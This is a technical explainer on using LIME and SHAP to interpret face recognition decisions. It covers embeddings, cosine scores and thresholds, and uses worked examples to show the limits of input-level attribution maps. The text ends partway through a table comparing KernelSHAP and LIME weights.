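# Explaining face recognition decisions with LIME and SHAP, and what input-level explanations miss in the embedding

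## How a face recognition system decides and what a post hoc explanation adds

Face recognition systems automatically compare images of faces to determine who they show. People use them to unlock phones, airports use them to check travellers against their passports, and police use them to search mugshots. Almost all current systems turn each image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and compare the lists. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers in advance, so the comparison produces a score but no explanation for it.

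LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are general-purpose methods for explaining a model's decision after it is made. Both hide parts of an input, record how the output changes, and give each part a number for its influence. For a face, the result is a map of how much each region, such as the eyes or mouth, influenced the output. But a face recognition system compares vectors, and it is not obvious how much a map of regions can explain about that comparison.

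### From photograph to score

A face recognition system works in two phases, enrolment and recognition (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*). During enrolment, the system extracts features from images of known people and stores those features. The enrolled images are called the gallery. During recognition, the system compares a new image, called the probe, with one or more gallery entries.

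Software has to find and align each face before comparing it with another. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then shifts, scales and crops the image so that they fall in about the same places every time. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five landmarks and produced crops of 112 by 112 pixels. A convolutional network then maps each crop to a vector of 512 numbers, called the embedding, and the system compares only these vectors. A colour crop holds 37,632 values (112 × 112 × 3), so the embedding compresses the image heavily. It also mixes scars, expression, age and every other visible cue, and Kim and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out afterwards which of them contributed to a match.

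Next the system divides each embedding by its own length. All embeddings then lie on a sphere of radius one and differ only in direction. The usual matching score is the cosine similarity, the dot product of the two scaled vectors. For a gallery embedding g and a probe embedding p, Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, give a formula equivalent to

s = (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

which runs from −1 to 1. The system declares a match if s reaches a threshold.

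A two-dimensional example shows how the scoring works (Deng and colleagues trained toy networks with two-dimensional embeddings on eight people to draw the geometry). Suppose the gallery embedding is (3, 4) and the probe embedding is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, the cosine of an angle of about 16 degrees. A second probe, of a different person, has the embedding (12, −5). Its length is 13, so scaling gives roughly (0.92, −0.38), and the score is about 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the first probe and rejects the second. Raising the threshold to 0.97 makes it reject both, even though the faces and embeddings are the same.

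The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, according to slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, which is the share of different-person pairs the system accepts, but raises the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs it rejects. NIST's verification test uses a default false match rate of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs, or about one genuine pair rejected in 93, the trade site Biometric Update reported in March 2026. An explanation of why a pair scored 0.96 must therefore also include the threshold to explain why the system accepted the pair.

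### Why there is no class probability

Training follows a different scheme. The ArcFace network learns as a classifier, with an extra layer on top of the embedding that holds one weight vector for each person in the training set. After scaling, the layer's output for person j is 64 cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and that person's weight vector. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

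P(j) = exp(64 cos θⱼ) / Σₖ exp(64 cos θₖ)

ArcFace's contribution is to add a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle for the correct person during training. To get a low training error, the network must then place images of the same person closer together than plain classification would require.

After training, Deng and colleagues discard the extra layer and keep the network that computes the embedding. The layer has one output for each person in the training set (85,000 in one of their sets), but a deployed system generally has to recognise people who are not in that set. The layer would divide a total probability of one among the people in the training set even when the photograph shows someone else. Its effect on the embedding remains after it is removed, so two photographs of the same person should still land close together even if that person was not in the training set.

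Most of the well-known explanation tools were developed for classifiers, where the quantity to explain is the probability or raw score of a class. Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025), in *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems*, observe that such tools cannot always transfer directly to systems that compare embeddings. For each enrolled person, they train a small network that takes a 512-number embedding and returns the probability that it belongs to that person. They can then apply ordinary classifier explanations to this network. Besides requiring a separate network for every enrolled person, the method loses some accuracy. On one set of unconstrained photographs, with ArcFace embeddings and a false match rate of one in a thousand, the false non-match rate rose from 3.9 to 5.6 per cent. In the standard design, which has no such classifiers, an explanation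 has to use the similarity score, or a quantity the analyst derives from it, as the output to explain.

### One comparison or many

The relevant score depends on the task. In verification, the one-to-one case, the system decides whether two images show the same person, using a single score and a single threshold. In identification, the one-to-many case, it searches a gallery of enrolled people for the person in the probe image. Closed-set identification assumes that the person is enrolled and ranks the gallery. Open-set identification must also be able to report that there is no match.

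The first probe from the example is (0.8, 0.6) after scaling. If the gallery contains only Anna at (0.6, 0.8) and Ben at (1, 0), Anna scores 0.96 and Ben 0.80, so a closed-set search returns Anna. If Anna's entry is deleted, the same search returns Ben, although his score hasn't changed. An open-set search with a threshold of 0.9 would then return no one. An identification therefore depends partly on the rest of the gallery, which a map computed from only the probe and the winning image leaves out.

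In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) distinguish investigation, where the threshold is zero and a human reviews a list of candidates, from identification, where the threshold is high and there is little human review. With no threshold, a search always returns candidates, even for a person who is not enrolled. In their tests on a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in close to 0.1 per cent of searches on good portraits. When the threshold allowed only one false alarm per thousand searches for unenrolled people, the two most accurate algorithms missed the right person in between 3 and 5 per cent of searches. (These are 2021 figures, and the algorithms have since improved.) Grother and colleagues also warn that a low score may come from two different faces or from a poor photograph of the same one.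 Someone reading a map of "dissimilar regions" therefore cannot assume that a rejected pair shows two different people.

### What kind of explanation LIME and SHAP give

Post hoc methods explain a finished model without altering it. The alternative is to build interpretability into the model's structure during training, which often reduces performance, according to *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, a survey by John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar. A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the system's inputs and outputs. Input-level attribution gives each pixel or image region a number for its effect on the score. These properties are independent. Grad-CAM, for instance, is a post hoc attribution method, but it is not model-agnostic because it uses gradients inside the network. LIME and SHAP, in the forms discussed here, have all three properties.

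The simplest model-agnostic attribution method is occlusion, which calculates the importance of a patch as the score for the whole image minus the score with the patch hidden. Suppose that covering the eyes in the first probe moves its embedding from (4, 3) to (24, 7). The new vector has length 25 and scales to (0.96, 0.28). Its score against the gallery image falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so the eye patch gets an importance of 0.16. The new score is still above the threshold of 0.5, so a region can be the most important on the map even if the system would accept the match without it. Occlusion is easy to apply to a product whose code is secret, but it can be slow. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that *xFace*, a perturbation method for face verification, needs 2,260 passes through the network to produce one map.

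There is some evidence that such maps can help people. John and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhong and Deng (a different Deng) hid the same region in both images of a pair, turned the change in distance into a heatmap, and showed it to people who had to tell lookalikes apart. The viewers' accuracy rose from 76 to 83 per cent. This improvement doesn't show that the heatmaps identify what the network relied on, because a heatmap can direct a person to the right part of the face even if the network relied on another part.

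### Stability, surrogate fit and fidelity

People who ask whether an explanation is "reliable" may mean any of three things, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

Stability is the degree to which repeated runs on the same image and model give the same explanation. LIME hides regions at random, so two runs use different samples and their explanations may differ. *Explainability Protocol and Methods (v2)* (Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues, 2023), a report from a European project on explainable face recognition, notes that LIME's explanations are sometimes unstable. Stability alone is worth little, because a program that marked the centre of every face would be perfectly stable. Grad-CAM comes close to doing this. When John and colleagues examined three networks trained on different face tasks, it marked mainly the centre of the face for each network.

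LIME fits a simple, usually linear, surrogate model to the system's scores on perturbed images, and the model's coefficients are the region weights in the map. Surrogate fit is how well this model reproduces those scores. The common measure is R², which is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations of the scores from their mean. Galdi and colleagues warn that a poor approximation can lead to a misleading explanation. An explanation can also be misleading when R² is high. A linear model with 50 region weights and an intercept can usually fit 51 scores exactly, giving an R² of 1, but the next 51 random images may produce quite different weights.

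Fidelity is the extent to which altering the regions an explanation marks as important changes the system's output. It concerns the system, whereas stability and surrogate fit largely concern the explainer.

A linear surrogate can misstate the effect of hiding part of a face even when there is no sampling error. Suppose a system returns 0.8 whenever at least one eye is visible and 0.4 when both are hidden. An analyst tests all four combinations and fits a linear surrogate by least squares. Every run gives each eye a weight of 0.2, with an R² of two-thirds, which many would find respectable. But hiding only the left eye in the complete image, the change a reader of the map would most naturally try, leaves the score at 0.8. The weight of 0.2 averages this zero effect with the drop of 0.4 that occurs when the right eye is already hidden.

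Even a perfect fit would be a fit to damaged images, because there is no neutral way to remove an eye from a photograph. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares introduce sharp edges, which a network may treat as features, and that blurring may fail to remove information, since modern networks cope well with blurred images.

### Why faces are harder than objects

When a classifier labels a picture "dog", researchers can check whether the explanation map falls on the dog, because object datasets come with boxes drawn around the objects. They score the explanation by how much it overlaps the box. The box only shows where the object is, though, and the network may have relied on something outside it. No such box exists for identity, because nobody can mark the pixels that make a face Anna's. A box around the whole face wouldn't help, because any map that stayed inside it would score well.

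Alignment makes this worse because one face fills nearly every crop, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. A map that highlights "the face" is therefore uninformative, and one that highlights the eyes looks plausible for everybody. The shared layout also doesn't ensure that the same position carries the same evidence in both images. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* compares faces patch by patch, and for genuine pairs in different poses, as few as 20 per cent of patches had their best match at the same position.

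Zhang and Günther doubt that "dissimilar regions" are always well defined for pairs of different people, since a human analyst can hardly say which parts of two unrelated faces should be the most dissimilar. One partial remedy, which John and colleagues call the inpainting game, is to replace a single feature, such as the nose, with another person's and test whether the explanation finds the change. This gives experimenters a ground truth for where the images differ, but only for faces they have edited themselves.

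### The kinds of evidence

Without a ground truth, a map can only be judged by indirect evidence. Repeated runs on one image measure whether the map is stable, but not whether it is correct. Masking tests come closer to measuring fidelity. The most common, deletion and insertion, remove or add pixels in order of claimed importance and record the score. Their results depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and Zhang and Günther note that no metric for visual explanations is universally accepted.

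Mathematical analysis can show what a region score must leave out, whatever the network. In the two-dimensional example, a probe at (0.352, 0.936) lies on the opposite side of the gallery image from the first probe but also scores 0.96 against that image, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two probes. How much such differences matter in a real system is an empirical question, which experiments can address by changing the embedding vector or testing what information can be recovered from it. These experiments require access to the vector, which commercial suppliers do not readily give. The templates that Grother and colleagues received for testing, for example, were proprietary binary data, ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

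## LIME applied to face identification and verification

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed LIME mainly to explain class probabilities (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). In a face recognition system, LIME can explain any of several scores, and its maps of the same photograph can differ a good deal depending on the score chosen.

### From masked images to region weights

LIME divides the photograph into d superpixels and generates random masks. Each mask is a list of d ones and zeros, with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one, so the mask for the intact photograph is all ones. By default, the standard software sets each entry to 0 or 1 with equal probability, fills each hidden superpixel with its average colour, and produces 1,000 masked images (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The model scores each image, and LIME calculates the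 explanation from only the masks and their scores.

The rows do not count equally. LIME gives more weight to masks that leave more of the image visible. In the default software the weight of a mask z is

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / 2ν²), with D(z) = 1 − √(share of superpixels visible)

where the kernel width ν is 0.25. A mask that hides a tenth of the superpixels gets a weight of 0.98, one that hides half gets 0.50, and one that hides nine tenths gets 0.02.

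LIME then fits the surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues state the general objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, x is the image, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models. L is the weighted error of g on the masked images, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates with non-zero weights for at most K superpixels. They select the K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

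The default software uses ridge regression, which keeps all the superpixels but penalises large coefficients. It minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

where yᵢ is the score of masked image i and βⱼ is the weight of superpixel j. This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the matrix with one row per mask and an extra first column of ones for the intercept β₀, let W be the diagonal matrix of proximity weights, and let y be the column of scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives

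β̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

The default λ is 1, which has little effect with 1,000 images and about 100 superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui set λ to zero in their analysis. Finally, LIME overlays the coefficients on the photograph, usually by highlighting the five superpixels with the largest positive values.

The L in LIME stands for "local", but the default masks produce images that are not very close to the original. If each of 100 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, more than 95 per cent of masks hide between 40 and 60 of them. The proximity weights can therefore only give some badly damaged faces more weight than others. In the scheme described in the 2016 paper, LIME first draws the number of visible superpixels at random, so some masks leave the image almost intact. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), lists poor locality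 among the method's known problems.

Superpixels also limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No set of visible and hidden patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. Blur and dim lighting pose the same problem in face recognition, since they can lower a matching score without any one region being responsible.

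### A face with three regions

To see what the regression does, suppose a face has only three regions, the eyes (E), nose (N) and mouth (M), and a matcher compares it with a second photograph. There are eight possible masks. The last column gives the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted with equal weight on all eight and no ridge penalty.

| Visible regions | Matcher's score | Surrogate's prediction |
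|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.075 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| N | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E, N | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| E, M | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| N, M | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| E, N, M | 0.7 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, a region's coefficient is the average score when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the equivalent result for a very wide kernel. For the eyes, the averages are 0.375 and 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.275. The nose and mouth each get 0.175, and the intercept is −0.075.

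For the whole face, the surrogate predicts −0.075 + 0.275 + 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.55, whereas the matcher returns 0.7. If the threshold is 0.6, the matcher accepts the pair, but the surrogate's prediction would reject it. The surrogate fits the eight images fairly well overall (R² = 0.86), but its error is largest on the whole face, which is the image being explained.

The error comes from an interaction among the three regions. Any two regions together score exactly the sum of their separate scores. All three should then score 0.4, but they score 0.7. The extra 0.3 appears only when the whole face is visible, and a linear model has no term for it. Least squares instead raises each region's coefficient by 0.075 and lowers the intercept by the same amount.

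The coefficients also depend on the kernel. With the default proximity weights and no ridge penalty, the eyes get 0.364 and the nose and mouth 0.264 each, and the prediction for the whole face rises to 0.627. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the drops in score that simple occlusion would give by hiding one region of the complete face at a time. So the weight of the eyes can be 0.275 or nearly 0.5 for the same photograph and the same eight scores. The ranking of the regions stays the same in this example, but the sizes of the weights mean little unless the analyst also reports the kernel.

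An analyst could explain the decision itself, since Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be a yes-or-no indicator. At a threshold of 0.6, only the complete face passes, and the equal-weight fit gives each region a coefficient of 0.25, so the eyes no longer stand out. At a threshold of 0.25, the eyes get 0.75 and the other two regions 0.25 each. Explaining the decision takes the threshold into account, but the coefficients become very small when the decision requires many superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui studied detectors that respond only when every part of a shape is present, and found that when the shape is spread over p superpixels, each superpixel has a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With 20 indispensable superpixels, each coefficient is about 0.000002, so a region the decision could not do without would be practically invisible on the map.

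### Four scores to choose from

The face studies explain continuous scores instead, but not always the same one. The two-dimensional example from the previous section can show how much the choice of score matters. The scaled probe embedding is (0.8, 0.6), Anna's gallery embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and Ben's is (1, 0). Hiding the eyes moves the probe to (0.96, 0.28). Suppose the person in the probe is yawning, and hiding the mouth moves the probe to (0.6, 0.8), the same point as Anna's embedding.

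| Score to explain | Whole probe | Eyes hidden | Mouth hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class "Anna" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of the masked probe to its own original | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Similarity to Anna's image | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Similarity to Anna's image minus similarity to Ben's | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.40 |

(The first row assumes a classifier trained on Anna and Ben alone, with their gallery embeddings as its weight vectors and the scale of 64 that ArcFace uses.)

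**Class probability** is a suitable score for closed-set identification with a classifier. In *XAI-FR*, Rajpal, Sehra and colleagues (2022) trained four image networks (LeNet-5, AlexNet, Inception-V3 and VGG16) to name the people in three face datasets. One dataset had 15 people, another had 40, and they limited the third to people with at least 70 photographs. They used 80 per cent of the images for training and split the rest between validation and testing. VGG16 did best, with test accuracies between 94 and 100 per cent.

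LIME highlighted somewhat different regions for each of the four networks on one test photograph, which all four classified correctly with probabilities between 92.78 and 99.92 per cent. Rajpal and colleagues then showed explanations for 20 photographs to 20 volunteers, who rated only how comprehensible the explanations were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The explanations for VGG16 averaged 3.35 and those for LeNet-5 averaged 1.75.

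Rajpal and colleagues also report that some highlighted superpixels lay in the background, and they propose to segment the background out in future so that it does not affect the explanations. This would be a mistake if the networks used the background, which is quite possible with datasets in which a person's photographs resemble one another. In that case, the highlighted background might be the most useful part of the map, because it would show that the networks relied on something other than the face.

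A class probability also depends on the other people in the training set. Suppose a classifier is trained on two people, and a photograph has a cosine of 0.60 with Anna's weight vector and 0.58 with Ben's. The softmax formula gives Anna a probability of 0.78. If hiding the chin lowers the cosines to 0.50 and 0.46, her probability rises to 0.93, even though the face has become less like hers. LIME would tend to count the chin as evidence against Anna. This correctly explains the classifier's output, but not what made the photograph resemble her. Deployed systems also normally produce no class probability for LIME to explain.

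In verification, the matching score, which measures how similar the two images are, is the natural quantity to explain. Mery and Morris, in *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, keep the enrolled image fixed, alter the probe and record the new score. In their example, ArcFace gives two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles a score of 0.5699. Removing one eye from the probe lowers the score to 0.4226, while removing an ear lowers it only to 0.5643. To adapt LIME, one puts these scores in the column y and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

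Mery and Morris tested their adaptation of LIME on eleven pairs made from photographs of one person. They fault LIME because the maps did not always mark the nose and the area around the eyes, and because the results varied slightly from run to run. The first criticism holds only if ArcFace relied on those areas in all these pairs, which cannot be determined from how the maps look.

Either image in a pair can be masked, so each pair has two maps. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, mask one image at a time and compare it with the intact version of the other. They avoid masking both together because a matcher can then mistake two unrelated faces for the same person. Their method replaces LIME's regression with a correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score, but uses the same score. They also call for explanations to account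 for the dissimilar regions when the system rejects a pair, which earlier definitions had neglected. Pair similarity can identify these regions because hiding one may raise the score. In the table, hiding the yawning mouth raises the similarity to Anna from 0.96 to 1.00, so the mouth counts as evidence against the match.

**Lead over a rival.** In identification, Anna's score alone doesn't explain why the search returned Anna. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, ask why the system picked the top match over the second. They argue that maps of pairwise similarity are not much help here, because the nose and the area around the eyes dominate them for almost everybody. They work instead with three images: the probe p, an image m of the same person, and an image n of someone else. The quantity they explain is the triplet loss,

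L = max(0, ‖p − m‖² − ‖p − n‖² + α)

where α is a fixed margin. If the embeddings have length one, then ‖p − m‖² = 2 − 2p·m, and the difference of the two squared distances is −2(p·m − p·n). Apart from the margin and the cut-off at zero, the triplet loss is therefore minus twice the probe's lead, its similarity to the right person minus its similarity to the rival.

Williford and colleagues do not use LIME, but one of their methods also masks small parts of the probe and measures the change in this loss. LIME can explain the lead just as easily. In the example, hiding the eyes turns a lead of 0.16 for Anna into a lead of 0.16 for Ben, so a closed-set search would return Ben instead. The map for similarity to Anna shows only a fall from 0.96 to 0.80.

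Lu and colleagues object that verification handles each pair independently, so a triplet does not correspond to anything the system does. This objection does not apply to identification, where the system compares scores across the gallery. For identification, *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) produces a separate similarity map for each of the five best matches to help people understand the ranking. The user has to compare the maps by eye, and the nose may contribute most of the score for two different candidates.

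A more direct method is to subtract Ben's coefficients from Anna's. Because β̂ is linear in y, the result equals the coefficients for Anna's lead over Ben, provided that both runs use the same superpixels, masks and weights. The subtraction has to come before any rescaling, because software that stretches every map to run from 0 to 1 removes the coefficients' original scale and zero point.

### Why similarity to the original cannot explain a match

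The remaining score in the table is the similarity between the masked image and the original. It needs no class labels or second photograph, so one map per image is enough. But the decision to accept or reject a pair depends on two images and a threshold, and this score uses only one of the images.

Suppose a system compares Anna's passport photograph with a new picture of her and accepts the pair, then compares the same passport photograph with a picture of Ben and rejects the pair. With the same masks, the passport photograph's self-similarity map is identical in both cases, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Lu and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier study that explained each face separately. They argue that the regions that are critical within one image need not be the ones in which two images are similar or dissimilar.

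Measuring similarity to the complete image also hides whether a region supports or opposes a match. The complete image has a similarity of 1 with itself, the maximum, so hiding a single region can never raise the score. In the example, the eyes and the mouth look about equally important because hiding them lowers the score by 0.06 and 0.04. But hiding the eyes makes the probe less similar to Anna, while hiding the mouth makes it more similar. A map of this kind therefore can't distinguish evidence for a match from evidence against it, and explaining a rejection requires identifying the evidence against a match.

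Even for a genuine pair, similarity to the original image is guaranteed to be a close substitute for similarity to the partner only when the two embeddings are nearly identical. If the pair scores s, the two similarities can differ by at most √(2 − 2s) for any masked version of one image. This limit is 0.14 for near-duplicates with s = 0.99, but 0.93 for the pair of Simone Biles photographs, with s = 0.57, which guarantees almost nothing. The two maps might still agree in a particular case, but an analyst would have to compute the pair map to find out.

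### The study by Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues

Self-similarity maps can still indicate which parts of a face affect its embedding, and an early adaptation of LIME to verification uses them for this. *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces LIME's class probability with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the masked and original images. The method divides each image into 75 superpixels and makes 1,000 masked versions, blacking out each superpixel with 60 per cent probability. It then smooths the coefficients and scales each map to between 0 and 1.

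At these settings, a typical masked image shows about 30 of the 75 superpixels, and almost certainly none of the 1,000 masked images shows as many as 50. The maps therefore describe how regions affect the embedding of a mostly blackened face.

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues examined MobileNetv2, which has 3.5 million parameters and produces embeddings of 1,280 numbers, and ResNet50, which has 25.6 million parameters and produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers. They trained both networks on about 3.2 million photographs of 35,016 people and then on another 3.1 million of 8,631 people. For verification they used 11,040 photographs of 368 other people, with equal numbers of frontal, three-quarter and profile views.

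**Comparison with the original LIME.** Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues first compared their embedding-based maps with maps of class probability, using two photographs of each of the 8,631 people in the training set. On average, both kinds put the most weight on the nose and the area between the eyes, with less on the eyes and mouth, and most of the face scored above 0.4. The researchers conclude that the embedding is a valid source for such maps. The agreement suggests that little is lost by dropping the classification layer. But neither score involves comparing two photographs, so the agreement does not support using the maps to explain comparisons. Averages over thousands of centred faces may also agree more closely than the individual maps do.

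The average maps for MobileNetv2 and ResNet50 were also alike, but the maps for some photographs differed considerably, especially when the face was turned away from the camera. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues thought this meant the networks might complement each other, so they averaged the networks' matching scores. The overall EER fell to 3.44 per cent, from 3.75 for MobileNetv2 and 3.84 for ResNet50. The relative gain was 4.1 per cent for pairs of frontal views and 10.3 per cent for pairs of profiles, where the maps differed more. This fits their interpretation, though averaging two separately trained networks often helps anyway.

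LIME can also explain the vectors that a network produces at each intermediate layer in the same way. In the first layers of both networks, the forehead and cheeks had the most weight, or mainly the cheeks in profile views. In the middle layers, larger areas of skin became important, and the eyes and mouth rose to about 0.6 on the scale. By the last layers, the nose and the area between the eyes had the most weight, and the eyes and mouth had fallen to about 0.5.

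Vectors from the early layers were poor at verification, and the EER fell only slowly until about three quarters of the way through the network. A self-similarity map of an early layer thus has clear bright regions even though the vector is of little use for recognising anyone. The map shows what changes the vector, whether or not the change has to do with identity, so it may not show how a network learns to find identity. The early emphasis on forehead and cheeks may come partly from the masks, since a black patch alters a large area of bright skin more than it alters a dark eye.

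The study's strongest evidence comes from deleting the pixels with the highest importance in the maps. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues set all pixels above a chosen importance to a neutral value and reran the verification test. At a cut-off of 0.8, this removed an average of only 1.6 to 1.8 per cent of each image. That is between 200 and 230 pixels in a 113 by 113 crop, a little more than one average superpixel.

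| Network | EER, intact images | EER, top pixels removed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetv2 | 3.75% | 5.61% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 3.84% | 5.17% | 35% |

A cut-off of 0.5 removed on average less than 10 per cent of the pixels, and the EER roughly tripled. Removing the same number of pixels at random raised the EER less. Performance fell most in comparisons that involved a profile view, particularly those between a three-quarter view and a profile.

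These results are good evidence that the maps find areas the two networks rely on when they compare faces, even though LIME was not applied to comparisons. However, the EER is calculated over a whole set of pairs, so it would also rise if the maps only marked an area that matters for faces in general. Random removal is also a fairly weak control, because many random pixels fall on hair, cheeks or background. Since the average map peaks at the nose, a stricter control would have been to remove a patch of the same size from the middle of every face. If that raised the EER as much, the individual maps would have added nothing beyond the fact that the middle of the face matters.

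## Shapley values and SHAP applied to face matching

In the three-region example, LIME gave the eyes a weight of 0.275 or nearly 0.5 for the same eight scores, depending on the choice of kernel. SHAP removes this choice by using a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its winnings, given what every smaller group of its members would have won, and showed that only one division satisfies a few plausible conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this result to model explanations and called the method SHAP.

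### Dividing a matching score among regions

For a face comparison, the players are the regions of the probe image. The payoff v(S) is the matching score when only the regions in the set S are visible. Game theorists call such a set a coalition. With M regions in the full set N, the Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in score when region i joins the regions in S. The first bracket comes from imagining that someone uncovers the regions one at a time. There are M! possible orders, and the bracket is the share of them in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a region adds, over all orders.

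In the score table from the previous section, the eyes alone score 0.2, the nose and mouth score 0.1 each, each pair scores the sum of its parts, and the whole face scores 0.7. The three regions can be added in six orders. The eyes add 0.2 in the four orders where they come first or second, and 0.5 in the two where they come last, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.7. Their Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 0.3. The nose and mouth each add 0.1 when they come first or second and 0.4 when they come last, so each has a value of 0.2. The three values sum to the full score of 0.7.

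Only this formula satisfies the following four axioms. Efficiency means the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the intact face minus the score with everything hidden. Symmetry means two regions that add the same amount to every coalition get equal values, as the nose and mouth do here. Under the dummy axiom, a region that never changes the score gets zero. Linearity means that if one score is the sum of two others, a region's value for it is the sum of its values for those two. So, as with LIME's coefficients, an analyst can get a region's value for Anna's lead over Ben by subtracting its value for Ben's score from its value for Anna's.

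Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list of properties. Their local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a region adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the region's value cannot fall. They prove that only the Shapley values have all three properties, so LIME must violate local accuracy or consistency whenever its coefficients differ from the Shapley values. In the example, LIME violates local accuracy because its equal-weight surrogate predicts 0.55 for a face that scores 0.7.

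### How a joint effect disappears

The Shapley formula splits the extra 0.3 for the whole face equally among the regions, adding 0.1 to each region's individual contribution. The values now add up to the correct total, but they no longer show the joint effect.

Compare a second matcher that simply adds 0.3 if the eyes are visible, 0.2 for the nose and 0.2 for the mouth.

| Probe image | First matcher | Second matcher |
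|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eyes hidden | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nose hidden | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mouth hidden | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values (eyes, nose, mouth) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the first matcher rejects the pair when any one region is hidden, while the second accepts it, yet their Shapley values are identical. An analyst therefore can't tell from these values whether the pair would still match if the person wore sunglasses or a scarf, although the table of coalition scores contains the answer.

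Overlapping evidence causes the opposite error. The system in the earlier example needs only one visible eye, so hiding either eye alone changes nothing. Yet each eye has a Shapley value of 0.2, the same as its LIME weight.

A matcher can be designed so that no one has to divide joint effects among patches afterwards. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* describes a network that computes its score as a sum of similarities between patches, either 28 by 28 or 56 by 56 pixels in a 112 by 112 crop, so each patch's contribution is part of the calculation. Features within a patch can still interact. Most deployed systems compare whole-face embeddings and do not compute such a sum.

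### KernelSHAP and its weights

Lundberg and Lee found a way to get Shapley values from LIME's regression. If the masks cover every coalition, the fit returns the exact values, provided that there is no penalty Ω and each mask z has the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of visible regions, and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks with that many visible regions. This method is called KernelSHAP. The formula divides by zero for the blank image and the intact face, which gives them infinite weight. The software forces the surrogate to reproduce the scores of these two images exactly.

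With three regions, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. Minimising the squared error under the two constraints gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 again. This surrogate is exact for the blank image and the whole face but overstates the score of every partly hidden face by 0.1 or 0.2. Its R² over the eight images is 0.53, compared with 0.86 for LIME's equal-weight fit. Shapley values can therefore be correct even when the surrogate fits poorly, but adding up the values of the visible regions is then a poor way to predict the score of a partly hidden face.

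The difference from LIME's weights is easier to see with eight regions.

| Visible regions | Number of masks | KernelSHAP weight per mask | LIME weight per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.008 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 56 | 0.008 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.021 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
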